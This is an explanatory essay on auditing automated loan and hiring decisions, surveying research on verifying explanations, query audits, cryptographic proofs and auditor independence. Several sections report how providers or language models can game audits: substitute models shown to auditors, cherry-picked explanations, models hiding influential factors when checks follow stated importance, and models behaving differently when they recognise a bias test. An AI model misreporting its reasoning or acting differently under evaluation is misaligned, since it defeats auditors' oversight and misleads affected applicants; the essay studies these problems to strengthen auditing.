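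Their bounds also apply to estimating how often explanations fail, which is harder than finding a single failure. If the bank claims that it refuses everyone in a region, one approved applicant from that region disproves the claim. Pooled letters can therefore show that a provider has been careless, but they can't confirm that its explanations are honest.

Actual refusal letters are harder to check than this framework assumes, because they don't state a region. "Delinquent past or present credit obligations" doesn't specify how many late payments lead to a refusal, or for whom. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that their definition excludes explanations based on Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Such an explanation has no clear region or rule to compare with other decisions. A regulator that wants checkable letters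 could start by requiring providers to state which other applicants the reason applies to.

### New queries

An auditor who can submit applications can make up applicants who fit the bank's description and see how the bank decides, instead of waiting for a billion real people to apply. As with the man–woman pairs, 44 queries give a 99% chance of finding an error if the bank's rule is wrong for 10% of these made-up applicants. But the applicants have to be realistic, or the results won't show how the rule treats real people.

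Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to query the model. Queries produce evidence about the specific model in use, and they let an auditor test situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test works on different kinds of model, so an auditor doesn't have to redesign it whenever the bank changes its software. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to inspecting every component.

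Auditors cannot answer some questions by querying a model, no matter how many queries they make. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a property as *testable* if two models that give the same answer to every possible input must also share the property. An auditor can test whether a change of neighbourhood can change the decision, but not whether the developers intended to discriminate, because a malicious developer and a careless one could produce identical models.

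Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a model adds up weighted facts about each applicant and refuses anyone above a cut-off, and each explanation describes the nearest applicant it would have approved. That applicant differs from the refused one in every fact that has any weight, in proportion to its weight. An auditor can therefore tell from a single query whether the model uses neighbourhood, because it will be the same for both applicants only if it has no weight. For decision trees, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri used the explanations to choose each new query. On a credit-default dataset, they needed an average of 54 queries to discover that a large tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

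These savings depend on the provider telling the truth. If it might not, the auditor also has to check the explanations, which can take more samples than the explanations save. Detecting an error of size Δ in the stated accuracy of a region-type explanation takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while testing random pairs of applicants without explanations takes on the order of 1/Δ. At Δ = 1%, that is 10,000 against 100, ignoring constant factors. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri conclude that an auditor who thinks the provider is likely to lie should ignore explanations of this type.

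The answers to queries could also be false. The guarantee Cen and Alur describe, that the results of black-box audits match how a system behaves in practice, holds only if the auditor is querying the system that makes the real decisions. A bank could connect the auditor to a model with fewer problems than the one it uses. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri acknowledge that if every answer comes from the substitute model, the auditor cannot detect the switch.

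As a partial remedy, the auditor can mix old applications in with the new ones and check whether the answers match the decision letters people received. This catches a substitute model that decides those old cases differently, but a careful bank could build one that doesn't. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

### The explanation procedure

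A provider can also mislead people by choosing which true explanations to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this for statements of the form "the bank would have approved the loan if…".

In their example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. Its software finds five profiles that it would have approved:

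| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Facts changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
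| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the one the provider's criterion ranks first. The provider has a set of models, a set of methods for generating explanations, and a criterion for ranking the results, with a fixed way to break ties. If this bank's criterion is to change as few facts as possible, it should tell the woman that she would have got the loan as a man earning €3,000 more (option 1). The bank doesn't want to admit this, so it tells her that she needs to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older (option 3).

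Option 3 is true, so an auditor who submits that profile will see the bank approve it. To show that the bank cherry-picked, the auditor must also know that the bank's criterion was the fewest changes, but the bank can wait until it has seen the list to name its criterion. Suppose it claims to prefer the smallest overall distance, rescales income and age so that the range in the table runs from 0 to 1, and counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distance is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for option 3 and √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for option 1. Option 3 now comes first, and the choice looks legitimate because distance is a respectable criterion.

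Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". They used a standard dataset of census records to test how well auditors could detect cherry-picking when given three different amounts of information. Their imaginary provider wanted to avoid explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status.

**Full access to the stated procedure.** The auditor has the model, the code, the stated criterion and the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The software generated ten candidate explanations per person. When the provider falsely claimed to pick the candidate at the smallest distance, checking ten people exposed the false claim. When it falsely claimed to pick the candidate with the fewest changes, checking the same ten people did not expose it, because many candidates tied for the fewest. Checking 100 people found 8 for whom an explanation with fewer changes existed.

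If something is wrong in 8% of cases, an auditor who checks ten people at random has a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.92¹⁰). Checking 56 people would reduce that chance to below 1%. A provider that lies about a precise criterion therefore runs a real risk of being caught. These checks are unlikely to expose a provider that chooses a convenient criterion after seeing the results, because its statement matches what it did.

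An auditor with **partial access** lacks something, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues generated explanations for the same 500 people many times with different seeds, sometimes allowing changes to any fact and sometimes forbidding changes to the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer facts on average, even though the software had fewer options. The software swaps in other people's details at random and stops at the first profile that works, so luck mattered as much as the restriction. Measures of explanation quality therefore didn't reliably reveal the cherry-picking.

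**Explanations only.** An auditor who knows nothing about the model, method or criterion cannot detect cherry-picking, because any explanation could be the top choice of some procedure. An auditor who knows that the model is simple can sometimes detect it. Suppose a bank says it uses a scorecard that adds up points, but in its letters it advises women to earn more and men to earn less. No such scorecard could produce both pieces of advice, because a higher income would move everyone's score in the same direction.

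These results are less discouraging for detecting discrimination than for detecting selection. An auditor with query access can resubmit the woman's application as a man's with €3,000 more income, whatever the bank's letter says. The bank may also have a decent reason to leave gender out of its letters, since she can't act on that information. It is probably better for letters to cover mainly what applicants can change, and for auditors to test the sensitive facts directly.

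Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators or industry bodies set the method and criterion for a whole sector, such as banking, instead of leaving the choice to each provider. Providers would also declare their seeds in advance, so an auditor could rerun the procedure and compare the results. Even a perfect match would not show whether the provider had tried other settings and dropped them, but the provider would have less to gain from trying them because someone else would have fixed the method and criterion.

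### The model and its development records

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains why an auditor who has the model cannot settle every question.

Reading code can show which facts a program uses and roughly how it uses them, but experts miss things. Heartbleed, a flaw that endangered most internet users, was caused by a common programming error that sat in public code for two years before anyone noticed. Commercial tools designed to find that type of error also missed it. Running the program can miss problems too, because nobody can try every input and a program may treat an untested case differently from a nearly identical tested one.

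Code review and testing work better together. If the code shows that a program treats all incomes above $80,000 alike, one test covers all of them. However, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially those designed with such proofs in mind. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to build in verifiability from the start.

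Having the code also doesn't show that the bank used it. They give the example of a lottery whose program draws random numbers. An auditor with the complete program and all its inputs still might not know whether someone ran it 50 times and kept the result the operator liked.

Development records answer other questions. Cen and Alur discuss three kinds:

- *Training data* can reveal that a group is badly under-represented.
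- *The training procedure* shows what the developers told the system to aim for. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. The company didn't detect the resulting problems until 2019. An auditor who saw the weighting could have asked about it earlier.
- *The model's structure without its weights* shows what goes in and how the parts connect. In a case like Earnest's, a list of inputs that included a college's average default rate would have been enough to raise the question.

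An auditor can't determine how a finished model behaves from its training data and procedure alone, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Cen and Alur would therefore start by querying the model and add records when the question requires them, as it usually will when, for example, the legal standard depends on intent.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Even with generous access, the auditor may be examining a different model from the one that makes decisions, and the provider may refuse to hand over the model at all. Cryptography can partly solve both problems.

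The first tool is a *commitment*. The bank runs its model's weights through a mathematical function and publishes the resulting short string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that produce the same string.

The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, though they look identical to him. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be right half the time by luck, but the chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After enough correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball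 is which colour. Modern systems can replace the back-and-forth with one file that a computer checks.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine these tools to verify explanations. In the case of a bank, their system works as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the commitment.
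2. An applicant sends in her details along with a random number of her own.
3. The bank's software combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate made-up applicants similar to her. Neither side can steer the selection.
4. The software runs the model on all of them and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, a widely used method called LIME. The facts with the largest weights are the explanation.
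5. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out steps 3 and 4 correctly with the committed model.
6. Her computer checks the proof.

In tests with 300 made-up applicants per explanation, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. With a more elaborate method, which first looks for the nearest applicant with the opposite decision, the proof took 4.85 minutes to generate and 0.30 seconds to check. The provider generates the proof and so does most of the computation, which seems fair.

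The system prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, and from trying random seeds until a flattering explanation appears. Applicants don't need to pool their letters, since each can check her own.

The models in these tests were tiny, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models consisted of five or six decision trees. Models this small may be enough for some loan decisions based on 20 facts, but they are far smaller than a language model that reads a whole file. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, whose answers come with proofs, so the approach can work at that scale in principle. But *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that proofs for the most advanced models take orders of magnitude more time and computing power than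 is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The bank's scorecard might add 40 points for living in a historically Black neighbourhood. The bank could commit to that scorecard, apply it to everyone, and send each applicant a valid proof, and it would still be discriminating.

Kroll and colleagues point out that software verification can prove that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification is detailed enough, lawful or good policy. It can guarantee what they call *procedural regularity*: the provider used the same rule for everyone, chose it before knowing who would apply, can reproduce each decision, and didn't control any random choices. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs that let the public check such guarantees. The guarantees are worth having because they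 stop an official from inventing a rule to reject one particular person, but a bad rule can satisfy all of them.

The explanation method can be unsound too. A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly doesn't show that LIME's simple formula describes the model well. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues also concede that a provider could train a biased model whose explanations look innocent, and their system would certify them.

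Proofs of training are a suggested remedy for corrupted models. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops one for XGBoost, a popular way to build models from decision trees. The proof shows that the provider derived its model from a committed dataset using the stated algorithm. This would rule out some forms of tampering, but the dataset stays secret, and the proof will be valid even if the data reflects 30 years of biased lending or contains merged credit files.

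Combining proofs with an inspection may be the most useful arrangement. An auditor examines the model once, in confidence, to judge whether it is acceptable and to confirm that it matches the published commitment. After that, each applicant can use a proof to check in a fraction of a second that the bank made her decision with the model the auditor examined. If the bank updates the model, it has to publish a new commitment, and everyone can see that the inspection is out of date.

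### Trade secrets, gaming and security

Providers that keep the reasons for their decisions secret from competitors and applicants may also resist giving auditors wider access. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax agency, where cheats would soon learn to avoid the signs of fraud if the agency published them. Training data may contain private financial or medical records, and each extra copy of a model could be stolen. Cen and Alur point out that some laws reflect these concerns. For example, the risk-assessment rules in California's privacy act don't require businesses to reveal trade secrets.

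These objections apply mostly to publication. An auditor bound to secrecy won't use the information to compete with the provider or game the system. Courts and regulators already see secrets that the public doesn't, as in the Austrian credit-scoring case. The auditor can also work on the provider's premises so that no copy leaves. But the provider then controls the machines, so the auditor needs a way to confirm that the model on them is the one in actual use.

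Query access is less intrusive and, as Etzioni and Li argue, doesn't expose a company's code, but the answers still reveal something about the model. In the example of the model that adds up weighted facts, the single explanation that settles whether neighbourhood matters also reveals the relative weight of every other fact, which would be valuable to a competitor. Providers can therefore reasonably ask for limits on who sends queries and what they do with the answers, but not for an exemption from queries.

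The security objection is strongest against handing over weights and code, and here the provider's interest should sometimes prevail. An auditor who wants to know whether late payments led to a refusal can learn a lot from queries and doesn't need the whole model. Deeper access is easier to justify when queries have revealed a difference between groups that nobody can explain, or when the auditor suspects that the bank has given them access to a different model from the one that makes its decisions.

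### Access levels compared

No row in this table covers errors in the data the bank received, such as the merged credit file.

| Access | What an auditor can verify | What an auditor cannot verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past decisions and explanations | Whether an explanation contradicts other decisions; how often explanations fail, if each covers many people | Explanations that cover very few people; how the system treats cases that haven't arisen |
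| New queries | Whether changing a fact changes the decision; whether a "would have approved if" statement is true | What the developers intended; how the system treats untested cases; whether the answers come from the live model |
| Explanation procedure | Whether the stated procedure produces the explanation and ranks it first | Whether the provider tried other procedures and dropped them, or chose its criterion afterwards |
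| The model itself | Which facts the model uses and, if it is simple enough, how it combines them | Whether the provider used this model for a particular decision |
| Development records | What the developers aimed for, and which data they used | How the finished model behaves |
| Commitment and zero-knowledge proof, without seeing the model | Whether the committed model and procedure produced this decision and explanation | Whether the model, the procedure or the data is sound or lawful |

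## Testing an explanation by changing the inputs

In 2019, Etzioni and Li proposed auditing decision systems by testing them on altered cases. Researchers have since measured what these tests detect, what they miss, and how a provider could game them.

### Measuring a factor's influence

A counterfactual test changes one input and sees whether the decision changes. To test a whole explanation, an auditor does this for every factor:

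1. Split the case into factors. For the car loan, these might be late payments, debts, income and neighbourhood.
2. Record how important the system says each factor was, from 0 to 1.
3. Replace one factor with other plausible values, leaving everything else alone.
4. Run each altered case and count how often the decision flips.
5. Do the same for the other factors, and compare the results with the stated importance.

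Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define a factor's influence as the probability that a randomly chosen replacement flips the decision:

Δ = P(decision with the replacement ≠ original decision)

The auditor estimates Δ as the share of *n* replacements that flip the decision. Suppose the auditor tries 20 other neighbourhoods and the bank approves the loan in 6 of them. The estimated influence is 0.30. The variance of the estimate is Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*, or about 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105, which gives a standard error of about 0.10. With only three replacements, the standard error would be 0.26, and there would be a 34% chance that none of them flipped the decision, which would make neighbourhood look irrelevant.

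The result also depends on which replacements the auditor uses. Moving the applicant three streets away might never change the decision, even if moving her across town often does. When Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of writing the replacements, average scores changed little but the estimates for individual factors changed noticeably. An auditor should therefore publish the replacements along with the result.

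### A hiring example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the test with a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A, a 28-year-old White man, arrives on time and has three years of experience. Candidate B, a 35-year-old Black woman, arrives five minutes late and has five years of experience. A language model must choose which candidate is more likely to be hired, and it picks A.

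| Factor | Importance the model states | Influence in the test | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, but removing the punctuality requirement changes it to B. The quadratic score is the negative of the sum of the squared errors, which is −1.00 here. Dividing this score by the number of factors and adding 1 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where this report gets 0.80.

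That seems generous for a report that misjudged two of five factors. The measured influences also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording by reversing the question, which should make any competent model name the other candidate. An influence of 1 for wording may therefore show only that the model responded to the reversal. A single identity swap is weak evidence that race and gender had no influence.

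### How the choice of checks can reward silence

Every check requires queries, so an auditor may be able to check only some factors. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a game. The auditor announces how they will score reports and choose which factors to check. The model, or its provider, then picks the report with the best expected score.

Honesty is the best policy if the choice of checks doesn't depend on the report. When the auditor checks a factor with stated importance *p*, the expected penalty is

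(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

The second term is sampling noise, which the report can't change, so the penalty is smallest when *p* = Δ.

Concentrating on the factors that the report calls important can give the bank a reason to hide a factor. Suppose that replacing the late payments always flips the bank's decision (Δ = 1) and replacing the neighbourhood flips it half the time (Δ = 0.5). The auditor can check one factor, with three replacements, and picks it with probability proportional to its stated importance. If the bank honestly reports 1 and 0.5, the auditor checks neighbourhood a third of the time, with an average noise penalty of 0.083, so the expected penalty is 0.028. If the bank instead reports 0 for neighbourhood, the auditor always checks late payments and finds that claim exactly right, so the bank avoids any penalty by hiding the neighbourhood's effect.

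Zhang and colleagues say that a rational model in the hiring example would report that nothing mattered, because such a report triggers no checks in their setup. But every influence there is 0 or 1, so there is no noise and an honest report has no penalty either. Reporting that nothing mattered does strictly better than an honest report only when some influences are between 0 and 1.

An auditor could counter this by giving a bonus for each reported factor they check, but that can reward false claims. Suppose the bonus is 0.25 and length of employment had no influence. If the bank reports its importance as 0.3, a check brings a penalty of 0.09 and a bonus of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.16. For a factor with no influence, any stated importance below the square root of the bonus, 0.5 here, produces a net gain. But the proof considers one factor at a time. When the number of checks is fixed, checking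 a false claim means skipping another factor that might have produced a larger gain, so inflating a factor's importance won't always benefit the bank.

A better remedy is to choose some or all of the checks without looking at the report. These are the expected penalties in the loan example:

| How the auditor chooses the factor | Honest report | Report that hides neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
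| In proportion to stated importance | 0.028 | 0 |
| 10% at random, the rest in proportion | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 20% at random, the rest in proportion | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Entirely at random | 0.042 | 0.167 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a small random share makes honesty better than reporting nothing, and find that 10% is enough in almost all of their test cases. In the loan example, 4.3% is enough to make honesty better than reporting nothing, but the bank still benefits from hiding only the neighbourhood until the share reaches about 18%. Even at 20%, the bank would do slightly better by reporting about 0.45 for neighbourhood than the true 0.5. Reporting the exact truth is optimal only if the choice ignores the report entirely. A 10% share therefore looks like a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee honest reporting.

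A bank that knows auditors test only the reasons in its refusal letters has an incentive to leave out the awkward ones, much as it would if the letters were given a quadratic score. It would have a similar incentive to leave out awkward decisions if it chose which ones to check, so the auditor should choose them.

### Results from five language models

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. They used three replacements per factor, for about 70,000 queries in total. The average scores were:

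| Benchmark | Task | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that draw on several paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ | Questions that test for social bias | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no commonsense questions | 0.458 |

Most of these scores are worse than they look. A model that stated 0.5 for every factor would score at least 0.75, because no squared error could exceed 0.25. The models averaged below 0.75 on the last two benchmarks and only slightly above it on HotpotQA. Noise in the tests may explain some of the low scores, since Zhang and colleagues consider the StrategyQA replacements the noisiest.

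A simulation then used the measured influences from 4,000 cases to model an agent that always picks the highest-scoring report. When checks followed stated importance, the agent reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when they had some. With a bonus, it exaggerated 63.1% of factors. When checks ignored the report, it reported every factor truthfully, and when a 10% share of checks was random, it reported about 98% truthfully. Two other standard scoring formulas gave the same pattern, so the problem comes from how the auditor chooses checks, not from the quadratic score.

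Real models behaved this way mainly when the researchers listed the possible reports with the expected reward for each. The models then almost always switched between hiding factors and telling the truth as the checking rule changed. The effect was much weaker when they had to work out the rewards themselves. So current models may not game an audit on their own, but a provider could calculate the rewards for them, and training that rewards high audit scores might have a similar effect.

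In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen did badly on the maths questions in an engineering interview while John did well, and answered that John is good at maths. It rated the importance of behaviour at 1.0, and of gender and qualifications at 0. In the test, changing either gender or qualifications flipped the answer, but changing behaviour did not. An auditor who checked only the factors the model cited would have found its claim about behaviour false, but would not have looked at gender.

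But this doesn't show that the model was biased. Swapping the two names throughout the story makes Helen the one who did well, so an unbiased model should change its answer. Swapping their performances produces nearly the same story, but the model didn't change its answer after that edit. At least one of the edits probably didn't change the story as intended, so an auditor should read a sample of the altered cases before trusting the counts.

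### Keeping or removing the cited evidence

Some explanations list evidence without indicating how much each item mattered. An auditor can test that evidence as a whole with the two measures from the first section: sufficiency (keep only that evidence) and comprehensiveness, also called necessity (remove it).

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applies both to a system that monitors network traffic in power grids. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a short description of each message, such as its direction, the type of command and the time since the last message, and labels it normal or critical. A second step copies out the items that supposedly support the label and proposes one change that would reverse it.

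| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the cited items | Label unchanged in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the cited items | Label flips in 73.15% of cases |
| Remove them from messages labelled critical | Label flips in 95.27% of cases |
| Remove them from messages labelled normal | Label flips in 44.19% of cases |
| Make the one proposed change | Label flips in 23.43% of cases |

The explanations of critical labels did well. The weaker result for normal labels makes sense, because a message looks normal largely because it contains nothing suspicious, so there may be no particular item to cite. The sufficiency result is harder to interpret, since each message has only about six items and keeping any two or three may preserve the label. A comparison with randomly chosen items would help settle this.

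The last row is the most worrying for loan decisions. A proposed change is the same kind of claim as "the bank would have approved the loan if you had owed $4,000 less", and more than three quarters of the proposed changes failed when Kong and colleagues tried them. An applicant who acted on such advice could spend a year paying off debt and still be refused.

The second step, which Kong and colleagues call an "auditor", is GPT-4o again with a different prompt. It must justify the label it receives and can't change it, so in the terms used here it is an explanation procedure. The researchers did the verification by altering the messages and running the classifier again.

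### Factors that mask each other

Changing one factor at a time can miss very important factors. In the first section, an applicant's late payments and debts gave her a refusal score of 0.90. Removing only one of them would still leave her score at 0.85 or higher, far above the cut-off of 0.5. Neither change flips the decision, so both factors have a measured influence of zero, although together they may well be the whole reason for the refusal.

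*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a minimal version of this problem, in which either of two pathways is enough to produce the output. When both are on, switching off one doesn't change the output, but when both are off, switching on either one does. The bank's auditor could likewise start with an applicant who has neither late payments nor heavy debts, and add each separately.

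Changing one factor at a time fails if a bank refuses only people who have both late payments and a second problem, because adding either one to a clean application doesn't change the decision. The auditor then has to change factors in combination. With 20 factors, testing all 190 pairs is manageable, but testing all 1,048,576 possible combinations usually isn't. If the provider discloses the score, recording it takes less work than testing more combinations. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 when late payments are added at least shows that they affected the score.

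### Unrealistic cases

Replacing facts independently can create applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in the same job. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a model isn't trained on such cases, so its response to them is extrapolation and reveals little about how it treats real people. In tests reported in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), two common ways of generating altered cases, including one that preserved the relationships between facts, often produced negative values for quantities that can't be negative.

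One solution is to use real records. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and their co-authors compared each case with others from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. This keeps the cases plausible and catches some combined effects. But the auditor is limited to the differences in the data, and there may be no real applicant who matches the woman in everything except her neighbourhood. Software can generate realistic cases instead, but someone has to verify that software too.

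### Proxies for a removed factor

If the auditor changes only an applicant's race on the form, a model that infers race from her postcode will give the same answer. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists surnames and occupations as other possible proxies for race. Sharma works at the lender Upstart, which has an interest in how regulators define proxies, but the proposed test is easy to check.

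The test looks for any range of values in which a group is heavily concentrated. An average correlation could miss this, because a postcode field may reveal little about most people and a lot about a few. The threshold depends on the group's share of all applicants, π, and on the strength of evidence required, *B*:

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

With *B* = 19, a fact is a proxy for a group that makes up half of all applicants if at least 95% of applicants in some range of its values belong to that group. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, the threshold is 37%. An auditor can then change the proxies along with race. However, Sharma tests one fact at a time, so two facts that reveal race only in combination would pass.

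Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, shows that changing protected characteristics can leave part of the gap in selection rates between groups unexplained. Barach used census data in which a high income stood in for advancing to the next hiring stage, set each person's sex, race and age group to the favoured value, and scored them again. Correcting the decisions that flipped brought the groups' selection rates substantially closer together, but not to legal parity. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features labelled as merit, such as education and weekly hours, that carry some information about group membership. Some of that gap may reflect legitimate differences and some may be discrimination by proxy. This test can't distinguish the two, so somebody has to decide which features an employer may use.

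### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may detect that two applications differ only in the applicant's name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. In the transparent version of their ranking test, a model ranked four copies of one application under different names. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality, and the researchers balanced names and quality across many requests. When asked afterwards what the request was for, models described transparent tests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised tests.

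The models ranked the four copies equally every time, even when the copies differed only by a hobby. The equal rankings therefore needn't have been a reaction to a test for racial bias, and the transparent ranking test couldn't show whether the models were biased. The disguised test found no clear racial difference, but its results for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out differences as large as those reported in an earlier study. Being listed first helped a candidate by at least as much as any racial difference measured.

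Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models that they were being evaluated, and measured bias fell in almost all of them. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found less than 2% bias in four models given simple hiring prompts, but substantial bias when the prompts included a real company's name, location and culture. With Meta's details, three leading models of the time showed racial bias of 6–9%. The realistic details may have increased bias for reasons other than recognition. Still, Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their reassuring results may not hold for a real employer's system. An auditor should use the provider's actual prompts and application forms, and mix test cases in with ordinary ones.

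### Scoring the stability of explanations

Auditors can also test whether an explanation stays the same when it should. This takes little effort, doesn't require judging whether the explanation is true, and can expose explanations that depend on chance.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes a test that runs an explanation method 50 times on the same case and measures how much the importance scores of different factors overlap. The result, *k*-stability, is the number of top-ranked factors whose order is reliable. If a bank's letter lists four reasons in order and *k* is 2, the order of the third and fourth may be due to chance. For one type of model, the explanation method SHAP was at least as stable as another method, LIME, in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

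Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, make small changes to the input, the model or the data and measure the average change in the explanation, which they call drift. Their index is 1/(1 + drift), so no drift gives 1 and a drift of 0.5 gives 0.67. Small changes to the input are a fair test only if the decision stays the same, since a different decision may need a different explanation. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) therefore discards any altered case that changes the decision.

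Both groups of researchers make clear that an explanation can be stable without being faithful. A bank that printed "length of employment" on every refusal letter would get a perfect stability score. Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explanation like this. It scored 1.00 for stability over time, but the factors it picked were useless for prediction (an R² of about 0). A method that picked very useful factors (an R² of 0.87) scored only 0.21 for stability. Conti and colleagues add that a faithful explanation can get a low stability score when two factors are almost equally important.

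Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, try to fix this by averaging stability with a measure of faithfulness to get a "Trust Score". They replace the top-ranked factors with average values and compute

1 − |change in prediction| / |original prediction|

Ralinirina and colleagues replace the factors that an explanation ranks highest, and they read a result near 1 as evidence that those factors matter. But their formula gives 1 when the replacement changes nothing, which would mean that the factors don't matter. In their study of malnutrition in Madagascar, replacing the three factors that LIME ranked highest for a neural network gave 0.984, and they call those factors genuinely important. If they used the formula as printed, the prediction moved by only 1.6%, compared with 16% for the three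 factors that SHAP ranked highest. Yet SHAP got a lower combined Trust Score for that network, 0.729 against LIME's 0.812. A regulator who relied on the Trust Score would have preferred the explanation that named the less influential factors.

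## What makes an auditor independent

Suppose the bank hires an outside firm to run tests like these. The firm checks the bank's language model with a copy of the same model, using logs the bank exported. The firm is a separate company, but it may soften its report to keep the contract, its model may miss whatever the bank's model misses, and the bank may have edited the logs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat these as three separate properties and grade each from 0 to 3:

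| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the system | What the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
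| 2 | A separate organisation that the provider hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No machine-learned component, and the auditor has its own source of data | Records from attested execution (explained below) |

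They designed the grades for audits of AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. They consider a conventional audit enough for a simple model that scores applications and leaves the decision to a human. The three questions still seem worth asking about any overlay auditor, especially one that uses AI.

Professional codes for auditors and New York City's legal definition of an independent auditor mostly address the first property. The second matters less for human auditors, because a person who rechecks a decision by hand shares no software with the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that "unknown is not independent", so they cap the second grade at 1 if either side refuses to disclose its components.

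The merged credit file shows why grade 3 requires a separate source of data. An auditor could write completely different software from the bank's, but if both programs get their data from the same credit bureau, both will list the woman as having paid late.

### The weakest link

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor runs the bank's model (0) on the bank's account of events (0), the audit gets a 0. Averaging the grades would hide such weaknesses, and Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a provider seeking an undeserved clean report needs only one. An auditor under the provider's control can approve anything, and an honest auditor with falsified records will reach the wrong conclusion.

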